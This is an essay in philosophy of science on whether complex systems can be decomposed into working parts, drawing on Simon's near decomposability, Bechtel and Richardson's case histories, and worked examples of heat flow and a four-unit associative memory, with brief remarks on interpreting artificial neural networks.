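# When Complex Systems Resist Decomposition: Modularity and the Limits of Mechanistic Explanation

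## Decomposition, localization and near decomposability

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by dividing it into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts produce the behaviour together. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, and many neuroscientists hope to explain vision this way. A much younger field, mechanistic interpretability, applies the approach to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. All three fields depend on the system being divisible into parts they can study. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson (1993) used historical cases from the life sciences to argue that this dependence is risky. Decomposition is a useful rule of thumb, but it assumes that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchically organized, which is sometimes false. Philosophers of biology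 and cognitive science have since debated what remains of the approach when the assumption fails. Their debate depends on a few terms that writers use in different ways.

### Parts, tasks and levels

To explain how the heart pumps blood, Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, point to its four chambers, which contract and relax, and its four valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. This list explains very little without an account of how the parts are organized. Blood has to pass from an atrium through a valve into a ventricle, and then through another valve into an artery. The two sides of the heart have to do this in parallel, and the contractions have to come at the right moments, which requires another part, the pacemaker. A mechanism consists of parts performing operations, organized so that together they produce a phenomenon. The phenomenon is whatever is being explained,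 and it determines what belongs in the mechanism, so someone explaining the sound of a heartbeat would draw up a different list.

Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a sum. Povich and Craver observe in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that the concentration of a fluid is a sum, and shuffling the particles does not change it. Two stacked toothpicks, however, can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone, and there is nothing mysterious about the whole having an ability that its parts lack.

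Researchers take mechanisms apart in two ways, which are often carried out separately by people in different fields. Structural decomposition divides a system into component parts, while functional decomposition divides its activity into component tasks. A biochemist can split a cell's breakdown of glucose into a series of reactions without yet knowing which enzyme catalyzes each one. A microscopist can likewise identify a part before anyone knows what it does. In 1952 George Palade found that the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, has an inner membrane that folds into its interior, and biologists needed several more years to learn what the folds were for.

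Localization joins structural and functional decomposition by assigning a component task to the part that carries it out. By the middle of the twentieth century, cell biologists had placed one stage of the cell's energy supply in the cytoplasm, another in the interior of the mitochondrion and the last in the folds of its inner membrane. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that when researchers have identified a part and a task independently, matching them makes both more credible. Their example is the Golgi apparatus. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude argued that this structure did not exist in living cells, supporting this by producing lookalikes from materials much like microscopists' stains. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for secretion. After that, no serious investigator, including Palade, doubted that it was real.

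Researchers want to divide a system into working parts, meaning parts that perform operations that help to explain the system. Not every division produces them. One could dice a cell into small cubes, in an example Bechtel and Abrahamsen take from the philosopher Carl Craver, and the cubes would be parts of the cell but not working parts. Researchers often have to guess where to divide a system before they know what operations its parts perform.

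Once researchers have found a working part, they can ask the same questions about it. The final stage of the cell's energy supply takes place in the folds of the mitochondrion. These folds carry small knobs made of an enzyme, which has an internal structure of its own. Vertical decomposition moves from a whole to its parts, and from those parts to theirs, for as long as doing so is useful. On this view, a level is a position in such a sequence. Povich and Craver put one activity at a lower level than another only if the first is a component of the second, so levels are defined only within a particular mechanism, and those in a star do not correspond to those in a starfish. Lower-level accounts do not replace higher-level ones. The chemistry of the enzyme explains what the knob does, but the arrangement of the mitochondrion still has to be explained at its own level.

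Researchers can also look beyond a system's parts. Yeast cells, for example, ferment only when glucose and a compound called ADP are available and oxygen is absent, which is a fact about their surroundings. Bechtel later called the study of parts "looking down", the study of their organization "looking around", and the study of the environment "looking up".

### Why Simon expected hierarchy

The classic argument for expecting natural systems to be decomposable comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and organization theorist who was also a founder of artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer what the whole will do. He thought that such systems are very often hierarchies, meaning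 that they are made of subsystems that contain their own subsystems, with or without a chain of command.

His argument starts with two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Their watches have about a thousand parts each, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones, so when he answers the telephone he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

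Simon supposed that a watchmaker has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then completes about 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of the subassemblies he starts. Hora has to finish 111 assemblies for each watch, but he loses only about five parts' worth of work per interruption, compared with about a hundred for Tempus. Simon multiplied these ratios and concluded that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long to make a watch. Counting instead the parts each man can expect to put in place per finished watch, roughly 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, gives a ratio nearer two thousand. The argument does not depend on the exact figure, and Simon himself said nobody should take it seriously as an estimate for biology.

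Simon did take seriously the dependence on stable intermediate forms. If simple things combine by chance into complex ones, and the combinations that hold together survive to be combined again, then things with stable parts will appear far sooner than things without them. He argued that we see mostly hierarchies because, among possible complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

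Povich and Craver report the obvious objection that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not put organisms together piece by piece. They answer that this misses the point, since the advantage of separate parts extends well beyond assembly. Such parts can also be regulated, damaged and repaired one at a time without upsetting the rest. That seems right as far as it goes, but two components that were once stable on their own may, over a long time together, come to depend on each other so closely that neither works alone. The watchmaker example therefore gives a stronger reason to expect that a system formed from separate parts than to expect that its parts are still separable when a scientist studies it.

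### Near decomposability and the heat example

Simon's second idea concerns the strength of interactions in the finished system. Molecules in a thin gas hardly affect one another, so a physicist can treat each as if it were alone. In a denser gas they do affect one another, but much less than the atoms inside a single molecule do. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when interactions between its subsystems are much weaker than those within them, but not negligible. He concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, through something like their average.

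His illustration was a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies from place to place, after a few hours it is even within each room but still differs between rooms. Some days later, it is even throughout the building.

A building with only two rooms and two compartments in each is small enough to calculate by hand. Let heat pass between the compartments of one room at rate 1, and between each pair of compartments in different rooms at rate 0.01. Write a₁ and a₂ for the temperatures in the first room and b₁ and b₂ for those in the second. Then a₁ changes at the rate

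(a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁) + 0.01(b₂ − a₁),

and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtract the expression for a₂ from the one for a₁. The terms in b₁ and b₂ cancel, and what remains is −2.02 times the difference a₁ − a₂. So a difference within a room decays at rate 2.02. Do the same for the averages of the two rooms, and the difference between them decays at rate 0.04, about 50 times more slowly.

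Suppose the first room starts with compartments at 30 and 20 degrees and the second with compartments at 20 and 10. An investigator who ignores the second room will predict that the first settles at 25. After two units of time its compartments are at about 24.7 and 24.5, so the prediction is good. It fails over the long run because the whole building approaches 20, but by then the investigator needs only two temperatures, one per room, instead of four.

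Let the insulation between the rooms get worse and this convenience drains away by degrees.

| Rate across rooms | Decay of differences within a room | Decay of the difference between rooms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, heat passes as easily between rooms as within them, so the separation is gone and the first room never behaves independently of the second. After two units of time, all four compartments are close to 20 degrees, and the investigator who ignored the second room is wrong by five degrees.

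The general mathematics is slightly older than Simon's essay. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, treated systems whose table of interactions has large entries only in blocks along the diagonal, one for each subsystem, with other entries close to zero. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived the accuracy of this approximation for systems that involve chance, and found that it depends on the strongest coupling between the groups and on the groups' internal character. Near decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and so is modularity, the broader notion of how far a system consists of parts that someone can study or change separately. Bechtel and Richardson's types of organization range accordingly from systems in which one part does the whole job to networks in which the parts have no distinct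 tasks. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, requires only that components be independent enough to say what each one does, and allows them to modulate each other all the time. This is a weaker requirement than modularity in the strict sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had in mind mental faculties sealed off from one another. A system whose parts keep distinct tasks but shape one another's activity through feedback is called an integrated system.

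Simon thought near decomposability mattered as much to human understanding as to physical systems. A system of a thousand parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form a hundred groups of ten, and the groups interact only as wholes, there are 9,450 pairs to consider. People need this simplification. In experiments by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe, people worked out the motion of simple pulley systems one pulley at a time, although the pulleys all move at once. They also found it considerably harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. People lose track when several components change each other at the same time, which is why scientists build scale models and run simulations.

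Simon wrote that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." We may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because we fail to notice the parts that are not. Simon did not settle the question, though he took the watchmaker parable as reason to think the first explanation was at least half the truth. A long record of successful decompositions is therefore weaker evidence about nature than it looks, since the failures would tend not to appear in the record.

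Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, doubted the condition itself. He found it "a little optimistic" to hope that the connections cutting across a hierarchy are the less important ones. He argued that those connections are nonlinear, meaning that their effects are out of proportion to their causes, and that nobody can predict those effects in general. The heat example does not answer this objection, because it is linear, so a small leak has a small effect.

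In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis on biochemical pathways, White (2016) makes a different objection, that near decomposability is the wrong requirement. A biochemist who studies one reaction in a test tube and then uses the result to explain the whole pathway needs the reaction to obey the same causal law in both places. This is separate from how strongly the reaction interacts with its neighbours. The building example supports White's point. Even with every rate at 1, each wall passes heat in proportion to the temperature difference across it, just as it would on a laboratory bench, so someone who had measured the walls one by one could still calculate the behaviour of the whole building. But White also holds that the laws of real pathways are highly sensitive to context, so decomposing them may still be difficult.

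### What people mean when they say that decomposition fails

Someone who reports that a brain or a network resists decomposition may be making any of three claims. These are easy to confuse because they all start from a failed search for parts with clear tasks.

The strongest claim is that the system has no separable parts. Taken literally, this is almost never true, since nearly everything has some smallest units that an investigator can identify. But a system can lack intermediate parts between those units and the whole. Povich and Craver give the case of regular networks of simple nodes, which contain no nearly decomposable structure at an intermediate level, and they still count such networks as mechanisms. The building with equal rates is a small example. Its compartments and walls remain, but the rooms are no longer useful, so an explanation has to go from the compartments to the building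 in one step. That is easy with four compartments, but with four billion the explanation might be too complex for anyone to understand, and "no separable parts" would then fairly describe the scientist's predicament.

A weaker claim is that the parts exist but nobody has managed to find them. Take the well-insulated building again, and imagine an investigator who cannot see the walls, happens to pair each compartment with one from the other room, and treats each pair as a room. Temperature differences within these supposed rooms linger, while the difference between them vanishes almost at once. The investigator may well conclude that the building does not decompose, although the problem is only how the compartments were grouped. Povich and Craver use the term "epistemic emergence" for cases where we cannot predict the whole from the parts because we have missed a variable, do not know how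 the variables interact, or lack the mental capacity or tools to follow them. Emergence in this sense depends on the investigators' limits, which better instruments or a faster computer may change.

A system's parts can also be in plain view but not match our names for its tasks. Bechtel's example is the governor, the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; when it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had compared the governor with an imaginary computer program for the same job, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and carry it out. The program divides neatly into subtasks, but van Gelder implied that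 the governor does not, and he offered it as a model for a science of the mind that would do without such divisions.

Bechtel replied that the governor does have parts with different jobs. The arms turn the speed of the wheel into an angle, the linkage passes the angle on, and the valve controls the steam. No part compares or calculates, although an engineer might list those tasks before looking inside. Bechtel drew the same lesson for the brain, whose components may do things that everyday terms such as remembering, deciding or parsing a sentence don't describe. Van Gelder's contrast partly survives, since the two devices do divide the work differently, but the problem is the list of tasks, which needs to be revised.

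The three claims also need very different amounts of evidence. A researcher can show that a system has working parts by identifying them. Showing that it has none requires either ruling out every other grouping and vocabulary or arguing from the system's structure, as one can for a building in which all the rates are equal. A failed search alone is evidence only to the extent that the search was thorough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adds that a mechanism's components can be spread out in space, so researchers sometimes have to give up localization, in the sense of one task in one place, without giving up the mechanism.

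### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a very long calculation done in steps. Its basic elements are units, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the computer multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a weight (a stored number that gives the strength of the connection), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Most language networks also contain attention heads. For each word or word fragment in a text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the words before it and brings in information from them accordingly.

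Training sets the network's weights without anyone assigning a task to any unit or head. The weights usually start out random. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, often millions of times.

This makes networks unusual objects of mechanistic explanation. Their builders can read every weight, record every activation, and silence any unit and run exactly the same input again, which no physiologist can do with a heart. The builders also laid out the units, heads and layers, so they already have a structural decomposition of a sort. But these may not be working parts, and they could have no more to do with the network's tasks than the little cubes have to do with the life of the cell. The watchmaker argument also gives little reason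 to expect modularity here. Training adjusts all the weights together, and engineers can save a half-trained network and resume the next day, so interruptions don't penalize a non-modular design as they did Tempus's. If trained networks are modular, the modularity has to come from something else, such as the layout, the data or the tasks.

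## Case histories: from single parts to interconnected networks

Biologists usually have to start dividing a system before they know whether it can be divided. They guess at its parts and what each one does, and revise the guess when it stops working. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson follow such guesses through research on the brain, fermentation, respiration and heredity, and end with networks in which they think the search for parts with tasks of their own no longer helps. When the book appeared in 1993, most philosophers of science still thought that explaining something meant deriving it from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the book the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", which explains things by their mechanisms instead.

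### Research as a series of choices

Philosophers had long left scientific discovery to psychologists. Hans Reichenbach held that no logical rules could run a "discovery machine", and that logic only has to judge theories once someone has thought of them. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the book's opening chapter, Bechtel and Richardson reply that discovery is a kind of problem solving, and that people solve hard problems without examining most of the possibilities. A chess game of 60 moves, with 30 legal options at each, can go in roughly 10⁸⁸ ways. A player can consider only a few of these and chooses them with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that assumes something about what a good solution looks like.

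A heuristic's assumptions make it fast, but they also determine where it will fail. The computer program BACON, for example, searched tables of measurements for simple numerical regularities, and it recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own data. But it could find only laws of the mathematical forms its programmers had allowed for, however much data it had. Bechtel and Richardson think decomposition and localization work the same way. Researchers who use them assume that a system's activity results from a small number of tasks, each carried out by a part that interacts little with the others. Their mistakes will therefore cluster in systems where this is false.

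The assumption saves a great deal of work. The book illustrates this with a calculation from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose an investigator wants to predict the genetic make-up of a population from its make-up at an earlier time, for *n* genes with *a* variants each. If offspring inherit each gene independently, the investigator can follow the genes one at a time and needs *n*(*a* − 1) numbers. If certain variants tend to be inherited together, the investigator has to follow whole combinations and needs *aⁿ* − 1. For ten genes with two variants each, that is 10 numbers in the first case and 1,023 in the second. For six genes with ten variants each, it is 54 and 999,999.

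Researchers who start from this assumption then face a series of decisions, which Bechtel and Richardson call "choice-points", and different decisions lead to different models. Bechtel and Richardson's chapters roughly follow the order of these decisions. Researchers first have to decide which system produces the phenomenon, and whether the control lies inside it or in its surroundings. Physiologists who studied respiration, for instance, had to identify the cell as the system responsible. Researchers can then attribute the phenomenon to a single part, or deny that parts will explain it at all, as Pierre Flourens did for the higher functions of the brain and the vitalists did for life. Those who continue to look for an explanation in the parts have to decide how to revise the model when one part turns out not to be enough. Sometimes they find that they described the phenomenon itself wrongly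 and have to start again from a new description.

At each stage, researchers can work upwards from the parts, isolating a component, disabling or stimulating it, and seeing what changes. They can also work downwards from the task, thinking of a set of steps that would do the job and looking for parts that carry them out. The chemist Justus Liebig worked downwards in 1842. He compared the chemical composition of food with that of waste products, saw that food is more complex, and drew up a complete scheme of nutrition in which animals only break substances down. The scheme was consistent with all his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that it was wrong, because animals also build up substances that they need.

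Histories like this are weak evidence in one respect, as Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge, because an author can pick the ones that suit the thesis. They therefore start with a habit of thought supported by independent evidence and use the histories only to see how much it explains. Their example is Miriam Solomon's work on the reception of continental drift. Psychologists had already shown in experiments that people give too much weight to vivid, first-hand evidence. Solomon used this finding to explain why scientists who had seen the plants, animals and rocks of the southern hemisphere accepted drift more readily than those who worked mainly with northern data, although everyone had access to the same data. Bechtel and Richardson concede that their own heuristic lacks experimental support of that quality. They also use it as a kind of null hypothesis about how research should proceed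 if nothing else interferes, so that departures from it point to other influences, such as technology or ideology.

This is a sensible use of history. One good case is enough to show that research which began with decomposition sometimes ended with a different approach. But the histories can't show how common any type of system is in nature, because nobody chose the cases at random and systems that no one has managed to explain tend to be missing from the record.

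### One part, then several: speech and language

In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who for many years had been able to say little except "tan", although he seemed to understand what people said. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that this region was responsible for articulate speech. Bechtel uses this as his example of direct localization, in which a researcher attributes an entire activity to a single component.

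Direct localization explains very little even when correct. Ylikoski writes in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that researchers learn what produces the effect but not how. If Broca was right, a small region of the brain produces articulate speech, but that doesn't explain how the region does it. Broca's proposal was useful mainly because it was specific enough for others to find its errors.

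In 1874, Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but used wrong or garbled words and had trouble understanding others. Their damage was in the temporal lobe, further back than the area Broca had identified. These patients did not fit the view, held by many people, that Broca had found the place for language in general. Wernicke believed that the mind works by associating sensations with movements, so he placed the memory of how words sound in the temporal lobe and the memory of how to pronounce them in the frontal lobe, with a pathway between them. This is a complex localization, in which each of several parts performs one component task and passes its result to the next.

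Wernicke's model also supported a prediction that Broca's could not. If both regions were healthy but the pathway between them was damaged, a patient should understand speech and talk fluently but often choose the wrong words. Clinicians later described patients with a disorder much like this and named it conduction aphasia. These later cases are better evidence for a division of tasks than the cases that suggested it, because Wernicke had not built the model to fit them.

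Ylikoski defends starting with proposals as crude as Broca's. A simple hypothesis can fail in only a few ways, so researchers know where to look next when it does. When a complicated hypothesis fails, there are too many possible reasons for anyone to know which part to change. Ylikoski also points out that complex localization demands less than its critics suppose, since it allows a component task to be spread over several places and one region to serve several activities that all use the same component task.

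That makes localization more plausible but also harder to refute. When a proposed localization fails, a researcher can always say that the task needs to be divided differently or more finely. Ylikoski accepts that scientists should begin to worry if attempts to explain cognition in this way fail "again and again", but he thinks cognitive neuroscience is too young for that worry. He does not say how many failures would be enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

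### Feedback: how yeast ferments sugar

Bechtel and Richardson next discuss fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Their chapter has the same first two stages as the history of language, followed by a third.

In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast cells, pressed out the juice, and found that the juice fermented sugar although it contained no living cells. He attributed the fermentation to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. This direct localization assigned it to one component of the cell without explaining how fermentation worked.

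Chemists then divided fermentation into a series of reactions. Carl Neuberg and others proposed chains of intermediate substances between sugar and alcohol, each produced from the one before. These were complex localizations of the same general form as Wernicke's, with different enzymes responsible for different steps and no later step affecting an earlier one.

Some results did not fit a simple chain. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young filtered the small molecules out of yeast juice and found that the remainder could not ferment sugar until they put the small molecules back. So the enzymes needed helpers, which biochemists call coenzymes. They also found that adding phosphate made the juice ferment faster for a while, and that a sugar carrying two phosphate groups accumulated in it.

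Biochemists needed several decades to work out why. Near the start of the process, the cell uses two molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, to attach phosphate to each molecule of sugar. Later steps make four molecules of ATP from the related compound ADP, so they supply the ATP that the early steps need. Two of the four ADP molecules come from the ATP used at the start, and the other two come from the cell's use of ATP for other work. The middle and last steps also depend on each other, because another coenzyme, NAD, picks up hydrogen in a middle step and has to release it in the last step, which produces alcohol, before the middle step can use NAD again.

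These loops make fermentation respond to the cell's needs. If the cell does little work, it uses little ATP, so ADP becomes scarce and the late steps slow down. Bechtel and Richardson describe the coenzymes as adapting the breakdown of food to the cell's work, and they call the early linear models "oversimplified in the extreme". Someone who studied each enzyme separately, with plenty of everything it needed, could learn what every enzyme does and still miss how the cell controls the whole process.

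But each enzyme still catalyzes its own reaction, which biochemists can identify, so decomposition and localization both still work here. Researchers did have to give up the idea that they could explain how active each enzyme is without looking at the others.

### Aggregative, component and integrated systems

Bechtel and Richardson sort systems by how much their organization matters. In an aggregative system it hardly matters, and the behaviour of the whole is the sum of what the parts do. They take their test from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who set four conditions: the parts can be exchanged for one another, changing their number does not change the kind of behaviour, regrouping them has no effect, and they neither help nor hinder each other. The last condition matters most. Neurons in the retina, for example, violate it because an active neuron reduces the activity of its neighbours,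 so together they are less active than one would expect from the light falling on each. Few interesting systems are aggregative, though a flowing fluid or a moving herd comes close.

Where organization does matter, how well a system can be decomposed depends on how much that organization affects the behavior of the parts. In a component system, each part's behavior depends on its own make-up and the inputs it receives, so one can study the parts in isolation and then explain the whole by their arrangement. In an integrated system, feedback and mutual correction also help determine what the parts do, so a part may behave differently in isolation than it does in the system.

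| System | What determines how a part behaves | How far one can decompose the system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | The part itself | Completely, since the whole is a sum | A flowing fluid, approximately |
| Component | The part itself, given its inputs | Nearly: one can study parts alone, but needs their arrangement to explain the whole | Fermentation as a simple chain of reactions |
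| Integrated | The part together with feedback from others | Minimally: one has to study parts in relation to each other | Fermentation with its coenzymes |

Component systems are those Simon called nearly decomposable. The boundary between component and integrated systems is gradual, and a system can cross it. Mitochondria descend from independent organisms, but nobody can now understand how they work without considering the cell around them. Bechtel and Richardson borrow a distinction from the biologist Clifford Grobstein to make the same point. Baboons often forage in groups but can also forage alone, so their organization is "facultative". Some flowering plants depend entirely on particular birds or insects for pollination, and some of those animals feed only on those plants. Their organization is "obligate", and taking it apart destroys what one wants to study.

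If a system is integrated enough, it may become unclear what its parts are. The ecologist Richard Levins, whom Bechtel and Richardson quote, remarked that a simple animal can be regarded as composed of cells, but that for some purposes it is better to think of the cells as partitions of the animal. An investigator can't then simply add more feedback to the model, because feedback has to connect parts.

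### The argument from interconnected networks

Bechtel and Richardson begin the book's ninth chapter, on systems of this kind, with the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who divided the nervous system into three levels. The lowest, in the spinal cord and brainstem, represents the parts of the body most directly. The middle level includes the motor cortex, and each higher level represents the same body again in more complicated combinations. In his view, damage at the top removes refinement and restraint from movements that the lower levels can still produce, so one can't expect each injury to remove just one ability. Jackson's levels still have different functions, so his theory goes only part of the way towards a network without separate tasks.

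The chapter's other two topics move further from single parts toward networks. The first is parallel distributed processing, an approach to cognition that became prominent in the 1980s, in which researchers model memory, perception or language with many simple units working at once. The second is gene regulation. Genes can switch one another on and off. The biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated large networks of such genes and found that they often settled into a small number of recurring patterns, though no single gene was responsible for producing a pattern. He compared these patterns to the different types of cell in a body.

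One can set out the argument that connects these cases in five steps.

1. Decomposition and localization require a system's activity to divide into component tasks, each of which makes sense when one studies the responsible part by itself.
2. In some densely connected networks, the units all perform simple and similar operations, and none of these is recognizably a step in what the network does.
3. The behaviour of such a network depends mainly on how its units are connected.
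4. These networks can still produce the phenomena that scientists want to explain, and scientists can show how by describing the units and their connections and working out the result.
5. An explanation can therefore be mechanistic without assigning component tasks to component parts.

The first step comes from the definitions in the book's second chapter, where Bechtel and Richardson write that localization needs components with functions "intelligible in isolation". The second step is easier to challenge because it includes the word "recognizably". A unit might have a task the investigator had not listed, as the parts of Watt's governor did. Dense connections are not enough to establish this step, and Bechtel later argued, against more radical critics of decomposition, that heavily interconnected parts can have different tasks.

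The fourth step depends on simulation. A working model proves that an arrangement of simple units can produce a certain behaviour, which is enough to support the conclusion about what kinds of explanation are possible. Determining whether brains or genomes actually work this way would require evidence from them.

### A memory with four units

A very small associative memory, which is not one of Bechtel and Richardson's examples, makes it possible to check the argument by hand. An associative memory is a network that can restore a stored pattern from part of it. This one has four units, each connected to the other three, and every unit has the value 1 or −1. There are three patterns to store:

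A = (1, 1, 1, 1)
B = (1, 1, −1, −1)
C = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The weight of the connection between two units is the product of their values in each memory, added up over all the memories. In memory B, for example, units 1 and 3 have the values 1 and −1, so B adds −1 to the weight of the connection between them.

| Connection | From A | From B | From C | Weight with A and B only | Weight with all three |
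|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2–4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The network restores a unit's missing value by multiplying the value of each of the other three units by the weight of its connection to that unit and adding the results. The missing value is 1 if this sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A sum of zero does not determine the value.

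With only A and B stored, four of the weights are zero, so the network splits into two independent pairs. The task of each pair is to keep its two units equal. Since A and B differ only in units 3 and 4, the second pair alone records which of them is present. Cutting the connection between units 1 and 2 does not affect units 3 and 4. An investigator who used decomposition and localization would explain this network correctly.

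Adding C changes all six weights to 1 or −1, and each now contains a contribution from every memory. The pairs are gone, but recall still works. For example, if the value of unit 2 is missing, the other units restore it correctly for all three memories. When they hold their values from A, the input to unit 2 is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For B it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and for C it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Deleting the connection between units 1 and 2 reduces the input to unit 2 to zero for both A and B, so the network can no longer restore that unit's value in either memory. For C, the input stays correct and doubles in strength, from −1 to −2. The same happens at unit 1, where the input drops to zero for A and B and rises from 1 to 2 for C.

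An experimenter could accurately describe this result by saying that the connection stores A and B and suppresses C, but that would be a poor account of where the memories are. The connection between units 3 and 4 has the same relation to the three memories, and A also relies on connections 1–3 and 2–4. Deleting any connection weakens two memories at the units it joined and strengthens the third there, so each memory is weakened by four of the six possible deletions. This is a distributed representation, in which each item involves many units and each unit serves many items.

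Recall is nevertheless easy to explain. Any two of the patterns agree in two units and disagree in the other two. When three units hold values from a stored memory, that memory's contributions to the weights push the missing unit towards its correct value with a strength of 3, and every other stored memory pushes the opposite way with a strength of 1. The net strength is 2 with two memories and 1 with three. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) also agrees with each of the others in two units, so storing it as a fourth memory should bring the strength to zero. It does, because all six weights become zero and the network loses every memory. We can therefore work out what this network will recall, how firmly, and how much it can hold without assigning a separate memory to any connection.

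In a sense, however, the work of the network does divide into storing A, storing B and storing C, because the weights are a sum of three sets of numbers, one for each memory. Each set covers all six connections. If the sets count as parts, the network has a functional decomposition, and only localization in particular connections has failed. If parts have to be separate pieces of the network, both have failed. An investigator who had only the final weights would also have to discover the sets, and could not tell from a weight of 1 which contributions produced it.

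### What fails and what remains

Bechtel and Richardson title the chapter's last section "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". The word "functional" matters because one can still divide a network into its units and connections, but not its task into component tasks. Localization therefore fails too, since there are no component tasks to assign.

If a network really is organized in this way, decomposition fails in principle, because better instruments would not uncover component tasks that do not exist. This limits the reach of the method but does not put complex systems beyond explanation. No one can tell in advance which systems the method will fail on. Bechtel and Richardson hold that researchers can find out only by assuming that a system is decomposable and seeing how closely the resulting model matches its behaviour. They write that decomposability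 is a good place to start, but "it may be no more than that."

They also recognize a more ordinary failure, false localization, in which researchers pick the wrong parts or work at the wrong level. The investigator who paired the building's compartments wrongly made the first of these mistakes. We can tell the two kinds of failure apart in the four-unit network only because we know fully how it was built.

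Ylikoski is much less willing to give up the idea of parts with tasks. He argues that there is already enough evidence to reject the extreme view of the brain as a single undivided whole, and that scientists have no real idea how to study such a system. They could describe what it does but would struggle to understand why. His first point is fair, but it leaves many intermediate possibilities open. The second is too strong as a general claim, since we can explain why the four-unit memory behaves as it does, as well as describe its behaviour. But that explanation depends on our knowing the three memories and on how regular they are, and an investigator of a brain has neither advantage.

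Whether the explanation that remains is still mechanistic depends partly on the definition. The account of the four-unit memory meets Bechtel and Richardson's 1993 definition, since it shows how the behaviour follows from the parts and their organization. Four years later, Bechtel wrote that a model is mechanistic if it identifies components and makes them responsible for specific tasks. By that standard, the account qualifies only if adding up inputs counts as a task. It probably should, since it is as definite an operation as opening a valve. But then almost any system whose parts follow rules is a mechanism, and we can know that a system is a mechanism without knowing whether people can understand it.

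## Brain research: looking down, around and up at vision

Neuroscientists know the visual system better than almost any other part of the brain. Bechtel, in the lecture *An Exemplar Neural Mechanism*, calls it one of the few cases in cognitive neuroscience where researchers know the basic structure of the mechanism. This makes it a favourable case for decomposition, so success here would not guarantee success with memory or reasoning. But the visual areas are densely connected, which makes the system a fair test of how far decomposition can go.

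Bechtel's 2009 paper on mechanistic explanation in psychology, "Looking down, around, and up", uses visual perception as its example. The contrast in the title is his own and does not come from the 1993 book with Richardson. Bechtel has described his emphasis on reassembling mechanisms and placing them in a larger environment as a later addition to that work. The same journal printed a commentary by the philosopher Denis Forest directly after the paper. In *The visual Brain in Context* (2007), Forest follows Bechtel in all three directions, from the brain's parts to their organization and then to the environment.

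### Looking down: which area does what

People are not aware of any steps between opening their eyes and seeing a room, so researchers had to find the steps indirectly, and their first clues came from brain damage. In 1881 the physiologist Hermann Munk reported that animals of several species had trouble seeing after damage to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and he concluded that basic visual processing happens there.

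Researchers also used brain damage to work out how to divide the task. In 1890 the neurologist Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two ways people fail to recognize what they see. Some cannot unite the parts of an object into a recognizable whole, while others see the object well enough but cannot connect it with what they know about it. Forest considers this approach typical of neuropsychologists. Lissauer started by analyzing what recognition involves, and he could explain the failures without referring to the metabolism of brain cells. Forest thinks dividing the brain more finely helps psychology only while each part still performs some cognitive operation, and he calls this kind of decomposition "horizontal" rather than vertical.

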